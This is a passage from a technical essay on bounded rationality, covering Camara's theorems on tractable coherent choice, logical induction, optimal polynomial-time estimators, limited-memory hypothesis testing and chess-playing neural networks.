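Camara's Theorem 1 covers agents for whom the decisions are interchangeable, so that swapping the results of two decisions makes no difference. It assumes that P ≠ NP. If such an agent's choices are coherent and tractable, its utility function must be a sum with one term for each decision:

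u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + u<sub>n</sub>(x<sub>n</sub>).

A function of this form is additively separable. An agent with such a function can make each decision without considering the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. This is also fast, since with 100 decisions the agent only has to evaluate the 200 listed options.

An investor who cares only about total income has a utility function of the form f(x₁ + … + x<sub>n</sub>). If this function is additively separable, the benefit when the second asset pays 1 instead of 0 can't depend on what the first asset pays. It follows that

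f(2) − f(1) = f(1) − f(0).

The same reasoning applies to every other amount, so *f* rises by equal steps and must be a straight line. The investor is then risk-neutral and finds a certain income of 1 exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or 2. A cautious investor whose utility is the square root of income would value the certain income at 1 and the gamble at 0.71. By Theorem 1, no fast program can make this cautious investor's best choice on every menu.

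To prove this, Camara translates logic problems into menus of choices. Suppose an agent can eat only one fruit before the rest spoil, so its utility is 1 if at least one fruit arrives and 0 otherwise. Take a list of clauses such as "v₁ is true or v₂ is false", and let each clause correspond to an equally likely event. For fruit 1, the agent chooses between a "true" option, which delivers the fruit in every event whose clause includes "v₁ is true", and a "false" option, which does the same for "v₁ is false". The other fruits work the same way. The chance that at least one fruit arrives is then the share of clauses that the agent's choices satisfy. An agent that always finds the best combination can therefore satisfy as many clauses as possible in any such list, a problem known as MAX 2-SAT. A polynomial-time method for that problem would imply P = NP. Camara constructs similar translations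 for every symmetric utility function that is not additively separable.

The theorem depends on correlated options. Suppose the investor's utility is −e<sup>−total</sup>, another cautious function. If the assets' returns are independent, the expected value of e<sup>−total</sup> is a product with one factor for each asset, so the investor can choose each asset separately. Theorem 1 still rules out this function because the theorem's menus include assets whose returns depend on the same events.

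### Decisions that affect one another

The restriction on utility functions is looser when goods are not interchangeable, as with consumer products. In one of Camara's examples, a person decides where to live and how much to buy of various products. The value of snow boots depends on the city, but once the city is fixed, the person can consider each product separately. The person can make a shopping plan for each city and then compare the cities. With ten cities and four possible quantities of each of 50 products, this takes 2,000 evaluations, whereas checking every combination would take about 10<sup>31</sup>. Camara calls this kind of method dynamic choice bracketing.

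Camara uses a graph to describe how much interaction between decisions a fast program can handle. Each node is a decision, and a line connects two decisions if the agent can't value them separately even when the others are fixed. The Hadwiger number of the graph is the size of the largest group of mutually connected nodes that can be made by deleting parts of the graph and merging connected nodes. It is 2 for the person choosing a city, however many products there are, and *n* when there are *n* decisions and each affects every other. A utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. By Theorem 2, choices that are both coherent and tractable must come from a Hadwiger-separable function. Theorem 3 is the converse for product menus and needs no assumption about hardness.

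Theorem 2 assumes that 3-SAT takes exponential time even with polynomial advice. This was an open conjecture when Camara wrote in 2021, but Aaronson reported in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the ordinary exponential-time hypothesis. If so, Camara's version is false too, because it rules out fast algorithms both with and without advice, and Theorem 2 would need a proof from some other assumption. Assuming that P/poly does not contain NP, Camara also derives a weaker result, that the Hadwiger number can't grow as fast as √n or any other fixed power of *n*.

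Theorem 3 is false as stated if the same assumption holds. Suppose the decisions form a flat square grid, and utility is the sum of the products of neighbouring results. A flat grid has a Hadwiger number of at most 4, so the theorem implies that a fast program can find the best choices. But menus for this utility function can encode the problem of finding the lowest-energy state of a flat grid of magnets in a magnetic field, which Francisco Barahona proved NP-hard in 1982. Dynamic choice bracketing works when the graph is close enough to a tree, as it is for the person choosing a city.

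### A good rule that fits no utility function

An agent can always be coherent and fast by adopting a utility function of a suitable form, but that function may differ from the score it is supposed to maximise. For objectives such as the square root of total income, Theorem 4 shows how this limits the fraction of the best possible payoff that a rule can guarantee on every product menu. If P/poly does not contain NP, no coherent and tractable rule can guarantee any fixed fraction as the number of decisions grows, yet some tractable but incoherent rules guarantee at least half. Camara calls this a trilemma because no rule can be coherent, tractable and approximately optimal at once. The written proof uses a step from Theorem 2, though the weaker result about powers of *n* would be enough.

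The first part relies on a menu where choosing separately for each asset gives a poor result. Suppose there are 98 assets and 100 equally likely events, and utility is the square root of the total payout. Each asset has a "spread" option, which pays 1 in an event reserved for that asset, and a "shared" option, which pays 1 in each of the last two events. An agent that considers each asset separately always picks the shared option, because it pays twice as often. The agent then has a 2% chance of receiving 98, so its expected utility is 0.02 × √98 = 0.198. The best selection has one shared option and 97 spread ones. It pays 1 in 99 of the 100 events, for an expected utility of 0.99.

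Deciding separately therefore earns a fifth of the best payoff, or a fiftieth with 9,998 assets and 10,000 events. An agent whose utility function links some of its decisions avoids this loss on this menu. But if the function is tractable, the agent must still value a large group of decisions separately, and a menu that uses only those decisions causes the same loss.

The rule that guarantees half is greedy. It takes the decisions in order and picks the option with the highest expected payoff given its earlier choices, as if every later decision would yield nothing. On the menu of 98 assets, it first picks a shared option, which has an expected payoff of 0.02, against 0.01 for a spread option. For the second asset, it picks a spread option, which raises the payoff to 0.03, while another shared option would raise it only to 0.028. It also picks the spread option for each remaining asset and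 ends with the best selection.

Camara proves that the greedy rule gets at least half of the best payoff whenever more is never worse and returns diminish. At each step, the greedy option adds at least as much to the payoff so far as the ideal option would. Because returns diminish, the ideal option would add no more than the greedy option did if the agent received it later, on top of everything else. Adding the entire ideal selection to the greedy one would therefore at most double the greedy payoff. Since more is never worse, the ideal selection alone can't have a higher payoff than the two combined, so its payoff is at most twice the greedy one.

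In an example with two fruits, the rule comes close to its worst result, and the example also shows why the rule's choices fit no utility function. The agent needs only one fruit and always decides about the apple before the pear.

1. In the first menu, a pear arrives if a coin lands heads, and the agent chooses whether an apple arrives on heads or on tails. It ignores the pear and picks the likelier side. If heads has a 51% chance, it picks heads and gets fruit 51% of the time, although tails would have guaranteed fruit.
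2. In the second menu, the apple arrives on heads, and the agent chooses the side for the pear. It now takes the apple into account and picks tails, even if the coin is fair.

Suppose some utility function *u* fits all these choices. The second menu, with a fair coin, requires

u(apple) + u(pear) > u(both) + u(neither).

In the first menu, the agent picks heads whenever the chance of heads is above one half, by however little. As that chance approaches one half, the expected utility of heads approaches half of u(both) + u(neither), and that of tails approaches half of u(apple) + u(pear). Therefore

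u(both) + u(neither) ≥ u(apple) + u(pear),

which contradicts the first requirement.

The greedy rule breaks only the continuity axiom, because it gives earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones. Even without that axiom, some good rules would be incoherent. Camara describes another rule that runs the greedy rule alongside any coherent and tractable one, then keeps whichever selection has the higher expected payoff. This combined rule can violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, which forbids choosing X over Y from one menu and Y over X from another.

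The combined rule is incoherent, but it never does worse than the coherent rule it contains, and it does better on some menus. If the agent has time to run both component rules, the combined rule therefore dominates the coherent one, which is the opposite of what the coherence argument concludes.

Camara (2024) made the same general claims in a talk abstract, and Camara lists the paper as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*.

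### Guarantees and averages

A bounded optimum needs a high average score, not a guarantee on every menu. If menus like the one with 98 assets are very rare, making decisions separately may be the best use of a limited machine. Such a machine can also read menus only up to some length, while the theorems concern menus that grow without limit.

In *Tractable Choice* (2023), Camara replies that this is an objection to the usual definition of rationality. Suppose a program finds the best option within a minute on 99% of menus but takes a year on the rest. A sensible agent could stop it after a minute and accept a worse option on those menus. The shortened program is fast on every menu, but it isn't rational by the usual definition, which requires the best choice every time. An agent judged by its average score therefore has less reason to satisfy the axioms on every menu.

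The combined rule also resolves part of the objection. It does at least as well as the coherent rule on every product menu, so its average is at least as high no matter how often each menu occurs. But this comparison does not count the extra time the combined rule takes. If the deadline leaves time to run only one rule, the coherent one may have the higher average.

### What a finite record can show

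An earlier result seems to conflict with Camara's. Maximising utility within a budget is computationally hard in the worst case, yet Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010), in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, proved that computational limits have no observable consequences for consumer theory. If a finite record of purchases fits some utility function, it also fits one that a program can maximise in polynomial time. A 1967 theorem by Sidney Afriat suggests why, at least for goods that people can buy in any quantity. Afriat showed how to build a utility function from the record by taking the lowest of several linear functions, one for each purchase. Standard methods can maximise such a function quickly.

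The two results are compatible because Echenique and colleagues only need to explain a finite record of choices, and they can pick any utility function that fits it. Camara considers a rule that covers every menu, and such a rule determines the utility function apart from its zero point and unit. Camara's example of the memorising program shows that no finite set of choices is intractable in itself.

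Risk also matters. Consumer theory is about definite bundles of goods, whereas Camara's agent chooses between lotteries. If every asset paid a known amount, the cautious investor could simply pick the highest-paying option for each asset.

An observer may never find out that an agent following the greedy rule is incoherent, because a utility function can fit any finite list of choices like the ones above. Suppose the agent picks heads in the first menu when the coin has a 51% chance of landing heads, and tails in the second menu when the coin is fair. A utility function that gives 1 for the apple and an extra 0.04 for having any fruit at all fits both choices. If the agent also picks heads in the first menu when the chance is 50.1%, the observer can reduce the extra amount to 0.004. Some small enough amount always works for a finite list, although no amount works for the complete rule.

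### Cached values that have to agree

Wentworth defends coherence without relying on trades or on anyone exploiting the agent. In his example, an agent has a number that it can change at each of ten steps, and its score depends only on the final number. To plan efficiently, it stores the best score it can still reach from each number at each step. Suppose its number at step five is 23, and it can keep 23 or change it to 22, 25 or 70. The value stored for 23 at step five must equal the highest of the values stored for those four numbers at step six. If the step-five value is 80 and none of the four step-six values is above 75, at least one of the five is wrong, and the agent can discover this by comparing only those entries.

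An agent that acts on wrong entries may pursue a score it can't reach and end up with a lower score than it could have had. If all the entries agree in this way and the final ones match the true scores, the agent gets the best possible result by always moving to the number with the highest stored value.

Each check takes little computation, but there may be far too many entries. In the investor's problem with 100 assets, a full table for the last decision would need an entry for each of the 2<sup>99</sup> combinations of earlier choices. A limited agent has to merge situations or estimate their values, and it may not have enough computation to make all the estimates agree.

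Wentworth and David Lorell, in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, prove a related result about behaviour alone. Their agent lives in a world without chance, always sees the current state, and cares only about the state at some final time. Suppose it can move between any of three rooms, A, B and C, at each step but always stays where it is. If staying in A is optimal, A must be at least as good as B and C. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so all three rooms must be equally good. In general, if a policy can be optimal only when all final states are equally good, its inconsistent choices link every final state to every other.

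The theorem needs the restriction to final states because, if the agent could earn rewards along the way, a reward for each step spent in the same room would make staying put optimal. The theorem would also place no constraint on the agent's choices if the final state recorded the route, because different routes would then never lead to the same state and the agent would never face the same choice twice.

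Even with this restriction, the theorem rules out very little. For example, if an agent wanders aimlessly among 99 rooms and avoids only the hundredth, its behaviour fits a utility function that ranks the 99 rooms equally and the hundredth below them.

Wentworth and Lorell expect the theorem to extend to policies that are nearly optimal. A policy within ε of the best value would choose inconsistently between two states only if their values differed by at most about ε. Here ε is measured from the unbounded optimum, which raises the same problem as low regret in the internal-model theorems. The greedy rule guarantees only half of the best payoff, so ε can be as large as half of that payoff. The trilemma therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but the theorem hardly constrains an agent this far from the optimum.

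### Looking coherent to a weaker observer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on risks from AI, takes computation into account. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, he argues that strong and general optimisation should remove any violation of coherence that humans can easily predict. Other violations may remain, but humans could not name one in advance. He allows for exceptions, such as a powerful system that runs a fixed set of algorithms and can't improve itself.

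Much of this claim holds despite the trilemma. The greedy rule's mistake with the apple and the pear is easy to predict, but a program can easily avoid it by comparing both options. A better program would search small menus completely and use the greedy rule only on large ones. Its remaining mistakes would be in menus where humans can't find the best selection either. Theorem 4 would still imply that a fast agent with a guaranteed fraction of the best payoff is incoherent somewhere, but an observer couldn't use the theorem to locate the incoherence.

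But an observer who designs the menu may have an advantage. Suppose the observer encrypts a secret key with a cipher the agent can't break, and uses Camara's translation to build a menu whose best selection reveals the key. The observer knows that selection and can predict that the agent will choose something worse. If the observer then offers only those two selections, the agent can compare their payoffs and will pick the one it passed over before. The agent's two choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, and an observer much weaker than the agent could foresee this, though the difference in payoff might be tiny. Yudkowsky's claim therefore needs an exception for observers who know something the agent can't work out.

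### A pressure with a limit

Katja Grace argues for a weaker conclusion in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). If an agent loses things it values through inconsistency, it has an incentive to become more coherent. It will do so only if it can detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, and if the likely loss is large enough to make this a priority. Grace thinks the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

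Her conditions fit a limited agent well, because detecting and repairing an inconsistency takes computation. In one of her examples, a creature is indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red ball. It might buy a red ball for fifteen and later sell it for ten, losing five. If this happens once in 10,000 decisions, the average loss is 0.0005 blue balls per decision. A check that used computation worth 0.001 blue balls per decision would use more than it saved. If the losing trades happened once in 1,000 decisions, the average loss would be 0.005 and the check would be worthwhile.

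Grace expects a creature that does reform its preferences to settle on a consistent exchange rate, such as twelve blue balls, rather than acquire an entirely new goal. It would then waste less and pursue its existing aims more effectively.

The trilemma is consistent with this pressure but implies that it can reverse. Suppose an agent's objective is the square root of income and its choices are already coherent and tractable. It can also run the greedy rule and keep whichever selection has the higher payoff. Its payoff then rises on some menus and falls on none. If the agent has time to run both rules and often enough meets menus where its payoff rises, selection for higher scores would push it away from coherence.

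## Whether the best limited predictor has coherent beliefs

A coherent agent needs probabilities as well as utilities. Savage's theorem derives both from an agent's choices, so an agent can satisfy his axioms only if the odds at which it would bet obey the laws of probability. Obeying these laws takes computation, because some logical relations between beliefs are hard to work out.

### Certainty about every consequence

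If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this rule to the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, arithmetic proves it, so even 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and a coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the reasoner must assign zero probability to the claim that it is. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, because it amounts to knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs.

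A reasoner with no time to compute the digit does best to give each of the ten possibilities 10%. If the true digit counts as 1 and the others as 0, the squared errors add up to 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.9, whatever the digit is. A reasoner who puts 100% on a random guess has a total of 0 one time in ten and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.8.

The ten equal probabilities satisfy some of the laws of probability. They add up to 1, as they should when exactly one of ten claims is true. They conflict only with the long calculation that determines the digit. A bookmaker who has done that calculation can profit by paying ten cents for a ticket that is certain to pay a dollar.

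Even with unlimited time, a program can't have coherent beliefs about all of arithmetic. It would have to give every provable statement a probability of 1 and every refutable statement a probability of 0, and logicians have proved that no program can do this. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) accordingly holds that one can't expect estimates made with bounded computation to follow the laws of probability. The best limited predictor may still obey some of these laws, and several theorems show which.

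### Prices that no quick trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 30% is an offer to buy or sell shares at 30 cents. Each day the reasoner publishes new prices, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell on day *n*, and an efficient trader decides in time polynomial in *n*.

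A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of truth values that the statements proved so far allow. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

In the long run, such a reasoner must be coherent. Suppose two statements can't both be true and their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents, while a share in "one or the other" settles at 80. A trader can sell that share for 80 cents and buy one share in each statement for a total of 70. The payouts cancel whether one statement is true or neither is, so the trader keeps ten cents and can repeat the trade every day. Garrabrant and colleagues use arguments like this to prove that a logical inductor's prices converge to values that obey the laws of probability.

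"Logical Induction" also proves that computable logical inductors exist. Its algorithm combines all efficient traders into one, with a limited budget for each. On day n, it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars, whatever the truth turns out to be, so the trader's total gain never exceeds a dollar. For such prices to exist, each trader's orders must change continuously as prices change.

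A logical inductor's beliefs become partly coherent well before the theorem prover can settle the statements they concern. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor learns by day *n* to give the three possible outputs on the *n*th input probabilities that add up to nearly 1, even if running the program would take far longer. For remote digits of π that no efficient trader can predict, the probability it gives to a 7 approaches 10%.

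But the definition rules out only unlimited profits, so a logical inductor may have absurd prices for its first million days. No computable formula can give the time an inductor will need to become confident of a given provable statement, because such a formula could be used to decide which statements are provable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of the computation a reasoner needs for a particular task. We therefore can't draw conclusions from the theory about the beliefs of a program that has one second per move.

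A logical inductor must also be slower than the traders that cannot exploit it. If an efficient trader could compute the price of the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents", it could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, gaining at least 50 cents a share every time. So no program that sets its prices in polynomial time can be a logical inductor for a theory that can describe computations.

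### The most accurate estimate in polynomial time

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, starts from accuracy instead of betting losses, which brings the theory closer to bounded optimality. In Kosoy's example, a car passes with the number 7614829 on its plate, and a friend offers ten to one that the number isn't prime. About one number in 16 of that size is prime. This one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance to about 24%, so the bet is worth taking. (The number is in fact 271 × 28,099.)

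A reasoner that also has time to divide by 7 should do so. Of the numbers that pass the first three tests, one in seven is divisible by 7 and so not prime, while about 28% of the rest are prime. Assigning probabilities of 0 and 28% to these two groups, instead of 24% to every number, lowers the average squared error from 0.181 to 0.171. The best estimate therefore uses every test that the reasoner has time to run.

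Kosoy's definition makes this exact. Questions *x* come from a known distribution, which depends on a size parameter *k*, and f(x) is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P that runs in polynomial time is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k),

where ε(k) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in *k*. Other versions of the definition allow larger errors.

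Computers can test whether a number is prime in polynomial time, so the optimal estimator for primality gives probabilities close to 0 or 1. But if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, there are yes-or-no questions that no fast program can answer noticeably better than chance. The input to such a question determines the answer, so a logically omniscient reasoner would assign probability 0 or 1, while the optimal fast estimator always assigns ½.

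Kosoy proves that optimal estimators nevertheless behave much like probabilities. Under suitable conditions, when they assign a probability of 30% to a set of questions, the answer is yes for about 30% of them. If two properties exclude each other, adding their optimal estimates gives an optimal estimate for "one or the other". For any two properties, dividing the estimate for "both" by the estimate for the first gives a conditional probability for the second given the first, provided the first is common enough. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem differ little on average, so these relations hold approximately whichever one an agent uses.

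An optimal estimator exists for every problem if the program may also use a short stored string and the definition allows a suitable margin of error. The string is the most accurate program of a given length and running time. That program is a bounded optimum whose score is squared error, so this theory is more informative about the best limited predictor than logical induction is. Its guarantees still hold only on average, and they improve as the limits grow. They allow gross incoherence on questions that rarely come up, and they don't give the size of the errors on any particular machine.

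### Promises and their records

An agent can also avoid losses without having a probability for every statement. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe an agent that faces a series of decisions, and each time picks an option and estimates its reward. It has a set of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

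- In the long run, its estimates don't exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must have fallen further and further behind the promises.

Suppose one option pays 1 if a remote binary digit of π is a 1, and nothing otherwise, while another always pays 0.4. A hypothesis that recommends betting on the digit and promises 0.49 earns about 0.5 on average, slightly more than it promises. The agent can't reject this hypothesis forever, so the agent learns to bet on the digit. A hypothesis that promises 0.8 for the same bet falls short by about 0.3 per test on average. After 100 tests it is about 30 behind, and the agent can safely ignore it most of the time.

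Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option has a payoff that a quick program can guarantee, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least as high. This protects the agent in the long run from schemes that extract money. They leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions would imply coherent beliefs like those of logical inductors. The theory covers only the reward from the present decision, so it doesn't apply to an agent that has to plan ahead.

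The extra time such an agent needs can be very small. If the hypotheses run in time proportional to g(t) on decision *t*, an agent can meet both conditions in time g(t) · q(t), where *q* can grow as slowly as one likes but must have no upper limit. Except in trivial cases, no agent can meet them in time proportional to g(t).

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which omniscience would be contradictory, as well as require a lot of computation. An agent can take ½ for certain, or choose a second option that pays 1 if the agent's own program takes the ½ and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew which option it would take would always prefer the other. Their agent learns that the second option never pays when chosen, and takes the ½.

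### Networks and the tests that smaller networks can run

The theorems so far concern what happens as time or size grows. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, prove a result about networks of definite size. A network with *n* nodes predicts the probability that an answer is yes, and its loss is the average squared error. A test is a smaller network with *k* nodes. It sees the question and the prediction, and outputs a number between −1 and 1. The predictor passes if

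| average of test × (truth − prediction) | ≤ γ

for every such test. If a test outputs 1 for some group of questions and 0 for the rest, this limits how far the predictions for that group can be too high or too low on average.

These tests can detect some incoherence. Suppose a predictor gives probability 0.7 to certain statements and to their negations, and to nothing else. Exactly half of these statements and negations are true, so the predictions are too high by 0.2 on average. If they make up 20% of all questions, a test that picks out predictions of 0.7 finds an average error of 0.04 across all questions, and the predictor fails if γ is 0.01.

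Błasiok and colleagues show that any such failure can be used to build a better predictor. Adding a suitable multiple of the test's output to the prediction lowers the loss by at least the square of the violation, here 0.04² = 0.0016. The corrected predictor has *k* + 2 more nodes than the original, *k* of them for the test. If the original had the lowest loss for its size, the lowest possible loss falls by at least 0.0016 when *n* increases by *k* + 2.

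That can't happen at many sizes. The lowest loss is always between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks grow, so it can fall by more than α over the next k + 2 nodes for at most (k + 2)/α values of *n*. For every other *n*, the network with the lowest loss passes all the tests with γ = √α. With tests of 98 nodes and γ = 0.01, there are at most 100/0.0001, or a million, exceptions. That is at most one in a thousand of the sizes up to a billion nodes, but the theorem guarantees nothing if every network under consideration has fewer than a million nodes.

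Penalizing a network's size instead of capping it removes the exceptions, because a network at its cap may have no room for the correction. Suppose the penalty is α/(k + 2) per node, so that the correction adds α in total. Any correction that lowers the loss by more than α then lowers the sum of loss and penalty, so the network with the lowest sum passes every test.

The theorem is about the network with the lowest possible loss, and finding that network may take unlimited data and training. Błasiok and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training methods find it. The result also doesn't hold for every kind of predictor. The best logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve, may be miscalibrated even overall, because the corrected predictor would no longer be a logistic regression.

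The same reasoning explains why coherence in all these theorems is relative to tests that need less computation than the predictor. If such a test can detect an error, a somewhat larger program can include the test and correct the error, so a predictor with room for this isn't the best if it still makes the error. Errors that no such test can detect may remain, as with the 10% probability for a digit of π. The best limited predictor may also keep errors that are easy to detect, if using the memory for something else improves its predictions more than correcting them would.

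### Learning from a coin with four memory states

Lack of memory can also stop a predictor from updating its beliefs correctly. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with both biases equally likely at first. By Bayes' rule, each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The order of the tosses makes no difference, and after enough tosses the rule almost always identifies the bias. But to follow the rule forever, the predictor must keep a running count that can grow without limit.

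Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, survey what learners can do when they have only S memory states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover found the limit for choosing between two hypotheses in 1970. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026), which extends the problem to data influenced by an adversary, gives their formula for the lowest long-run error:

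1 / (1 + √(γ<sup>S−1</sup>)).

Here γ is the strongest likelihood ratio a single observation can give for one hypothesis, multiplied by the strongest for the other. For the coin, γ is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. With four states, the lowest error is 1/(1 + 1.5³), or 22.9%.

A simple counter moves up one state after a head and down one after a tail, and stays put if there is no further state in that direction. In state 3 or 4, it guesses that the coin favours heads. Hellman and Cover improve on this counter by making the end states hard to leave. In the version below, the machine leaves state 4 after only 1% of tails and state 1 after only 1% of heads. The last two columns show how much time each machine spends in each state if the coin favours heads.

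| State | Probability that the coin favours heads, given the state | Time in state, simple counter | Time in state, randomised counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 12.3% | 22.7% |
| 2 | 40% | 18.5% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 60% | 27.7% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 77% | 41.5% | 76.5% |

The simple counter is wrong 30.8% of the time, and the randomised counter 23.0%. Making the end states even harder to leave brings the randomised counter's error arbitrarily close to 22.9%.

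The probabilities in the second column are correct for someone who knows only which state the machine is in, so at any one time the machine's beliefs can be coherent. But it departs from Bayes' rule when it updates those beliefs. Suppose it is in state 2, where its probability is 40%, and the next three tosses are two heads and a tail. By Bayes' rule, the probability should rise to 50%, whatever the order of the tosses. If the heads come first, the randomised counter reaches state 4, where its probability is 77%, and almost always stays there. If the tail comes first, it drops to state 1, where its probability is 23%, and almost always stays there.

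State 4 has odds of 3.375 to 1. A tail should reduce them to 2.25 to 1, but no state has those odds. They lie between state 3, at 1.5 to 1, and state 4, and differ from each by a factor of 1.5. The machine has to round, and it makes fewer errors in the long run by nearly always staying in state 4.

The best machine may also ignore most of what it observes. Suppose that a sensor gives a strong signal for a hypothesis 8% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 2% of the time if it is false. It gives a weak signal for the hypothesis 54% of the time if it is true and 36% if it is false. Signals against the hypothesis have the same probabilities, with true and false swapped. A four-state randomised counter that moves on every signal can't get its error below 18.7%. One that moves only on strong signals can reduce its error to almost 1.5%, although it ignores nine signals out of ten. It does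 better because a machine with so few states can make only a few moves before it reaches the last state, so each move should reflect as much evidence as possible.

These results depend on the learner having plenty of time. If the coin favours heads, the randomised counter takes about 356 tosses on average to get from state 1 to state 4, while the simple counter takes about eight. A learner that had to answer after 100 tosses should leave the end states more readily. Berg and colleagues point out that a learner with a clock that doesn't count towards its memory can make its error arbitrarily small with only three states. They exclude such learners because keeping time takes memory too.

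*Deterministic Finite-Memory Bias Estimation* (2022) describes a 1971 proof by Hellman and Cover that, for any number of states, there are problems on which every deterministic machine with that many states does hardly better than chance, while a randomised one is almost always right. But a machine that extracts random bits from its data has to store them, which may take much more memory, according to *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (2020).

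*Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2014) studies a learner that may have to make a decision after any observation. Wilson treats each memory state as a separate player who knows only that the process has reached that state. Under the best rule, these players all act as if maximising expected payoffs in the same decision problem. The rule still produces human biases, such as "stickiness", a reluctance to change one's mind. The learner's choices can therefore fit expected-utility maximisation at every step, given what it remembers, even though its beliefs don't follow Bayes' rule from one observation to the next.

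## What trained networks show

Nobody can compute the best program for a realistic machine, but trained neural networks are limited programs that perform well, and researchers can examine how they work. A network's architecture fixes how many weights it has and how much arithmetic it does on each pass, so the architecture corresponds to the machine and each setting of the weights corresponds to a program. The bounded optimum is the setting with the highest score. Training finds a good setting, but nobody knows how far it falls short of the best one.

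Finding better weights for a trained network proves that it is not optimal for its size. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) added one fixed vector to the activations (the numbers passed between layers) of the network that suggests moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The share of chess puzzles it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. A network of the same size could have this vector built into its weights, so the original was at least 3.8 percentage points below the best possible score on those puzzles. The vector might still harm play in whole games, which is what Leela is trained for. To put an upper limit on the gap, one would have to rule out every other setting of the weights.

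If a trained network plans, we know that training can produce a planner of that size, but the best network of the same size might do something else. If a trained network has no world model, a better network of the same size might still have one.

### Strong chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well amortised optimisation works in chess. They took ten million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading search-based engine, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion estimates took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. They then trained transformers to reproduce the estimates. To play, the program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest estimate. It generates no replies or later positions,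 so the network's estimates work much like the cached values in the model of Daw and colleagues.

| Player | Weights | Rating in a tournament between programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 9 million | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Medium transformer | 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Large transformer | 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | not comparable | 2711 | 99.8% |

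The large transformer reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. Memorization can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

The network was rated 2895 against people on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs, perhaps partly because people resign lost positions and programs don't. It also couldn't tell a quick win from a slow one and sometimes made aimless moves in winning positions, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five looked at least 99% certain to win. The network was still 412 points weaker than its teacher, and by the usual rating formula it would take about 9% of the points in games between them.

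Computer chess tournaments come closer to a search for the bounded optimum, because developers compete to write the strongest program under a time limit. Stored answers can produce very strong chess without search, but the best known programs for these tournaments combine learned evaluation with search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, which aren't directly comparable with the ratings above. Ruoss and colleagues expect that their own networks would be too slow to do well in such tournaments. They also acknowledge that networks of similar size from the Leela team, described in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), play better with less computation.

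### What probes and interventions establish

A network that plays without external search might still look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela's move-choosing network, which has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives mate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

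Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations, and it identified White's second move with 92% accuracy. They also ran an intervention, replacing the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered board to see how the output changed. When they did this at layer 10 for the square where White's second move would land, the log-odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The average fall was 0.55 for the most sensitive of the squares that had no special role in the puzzle.

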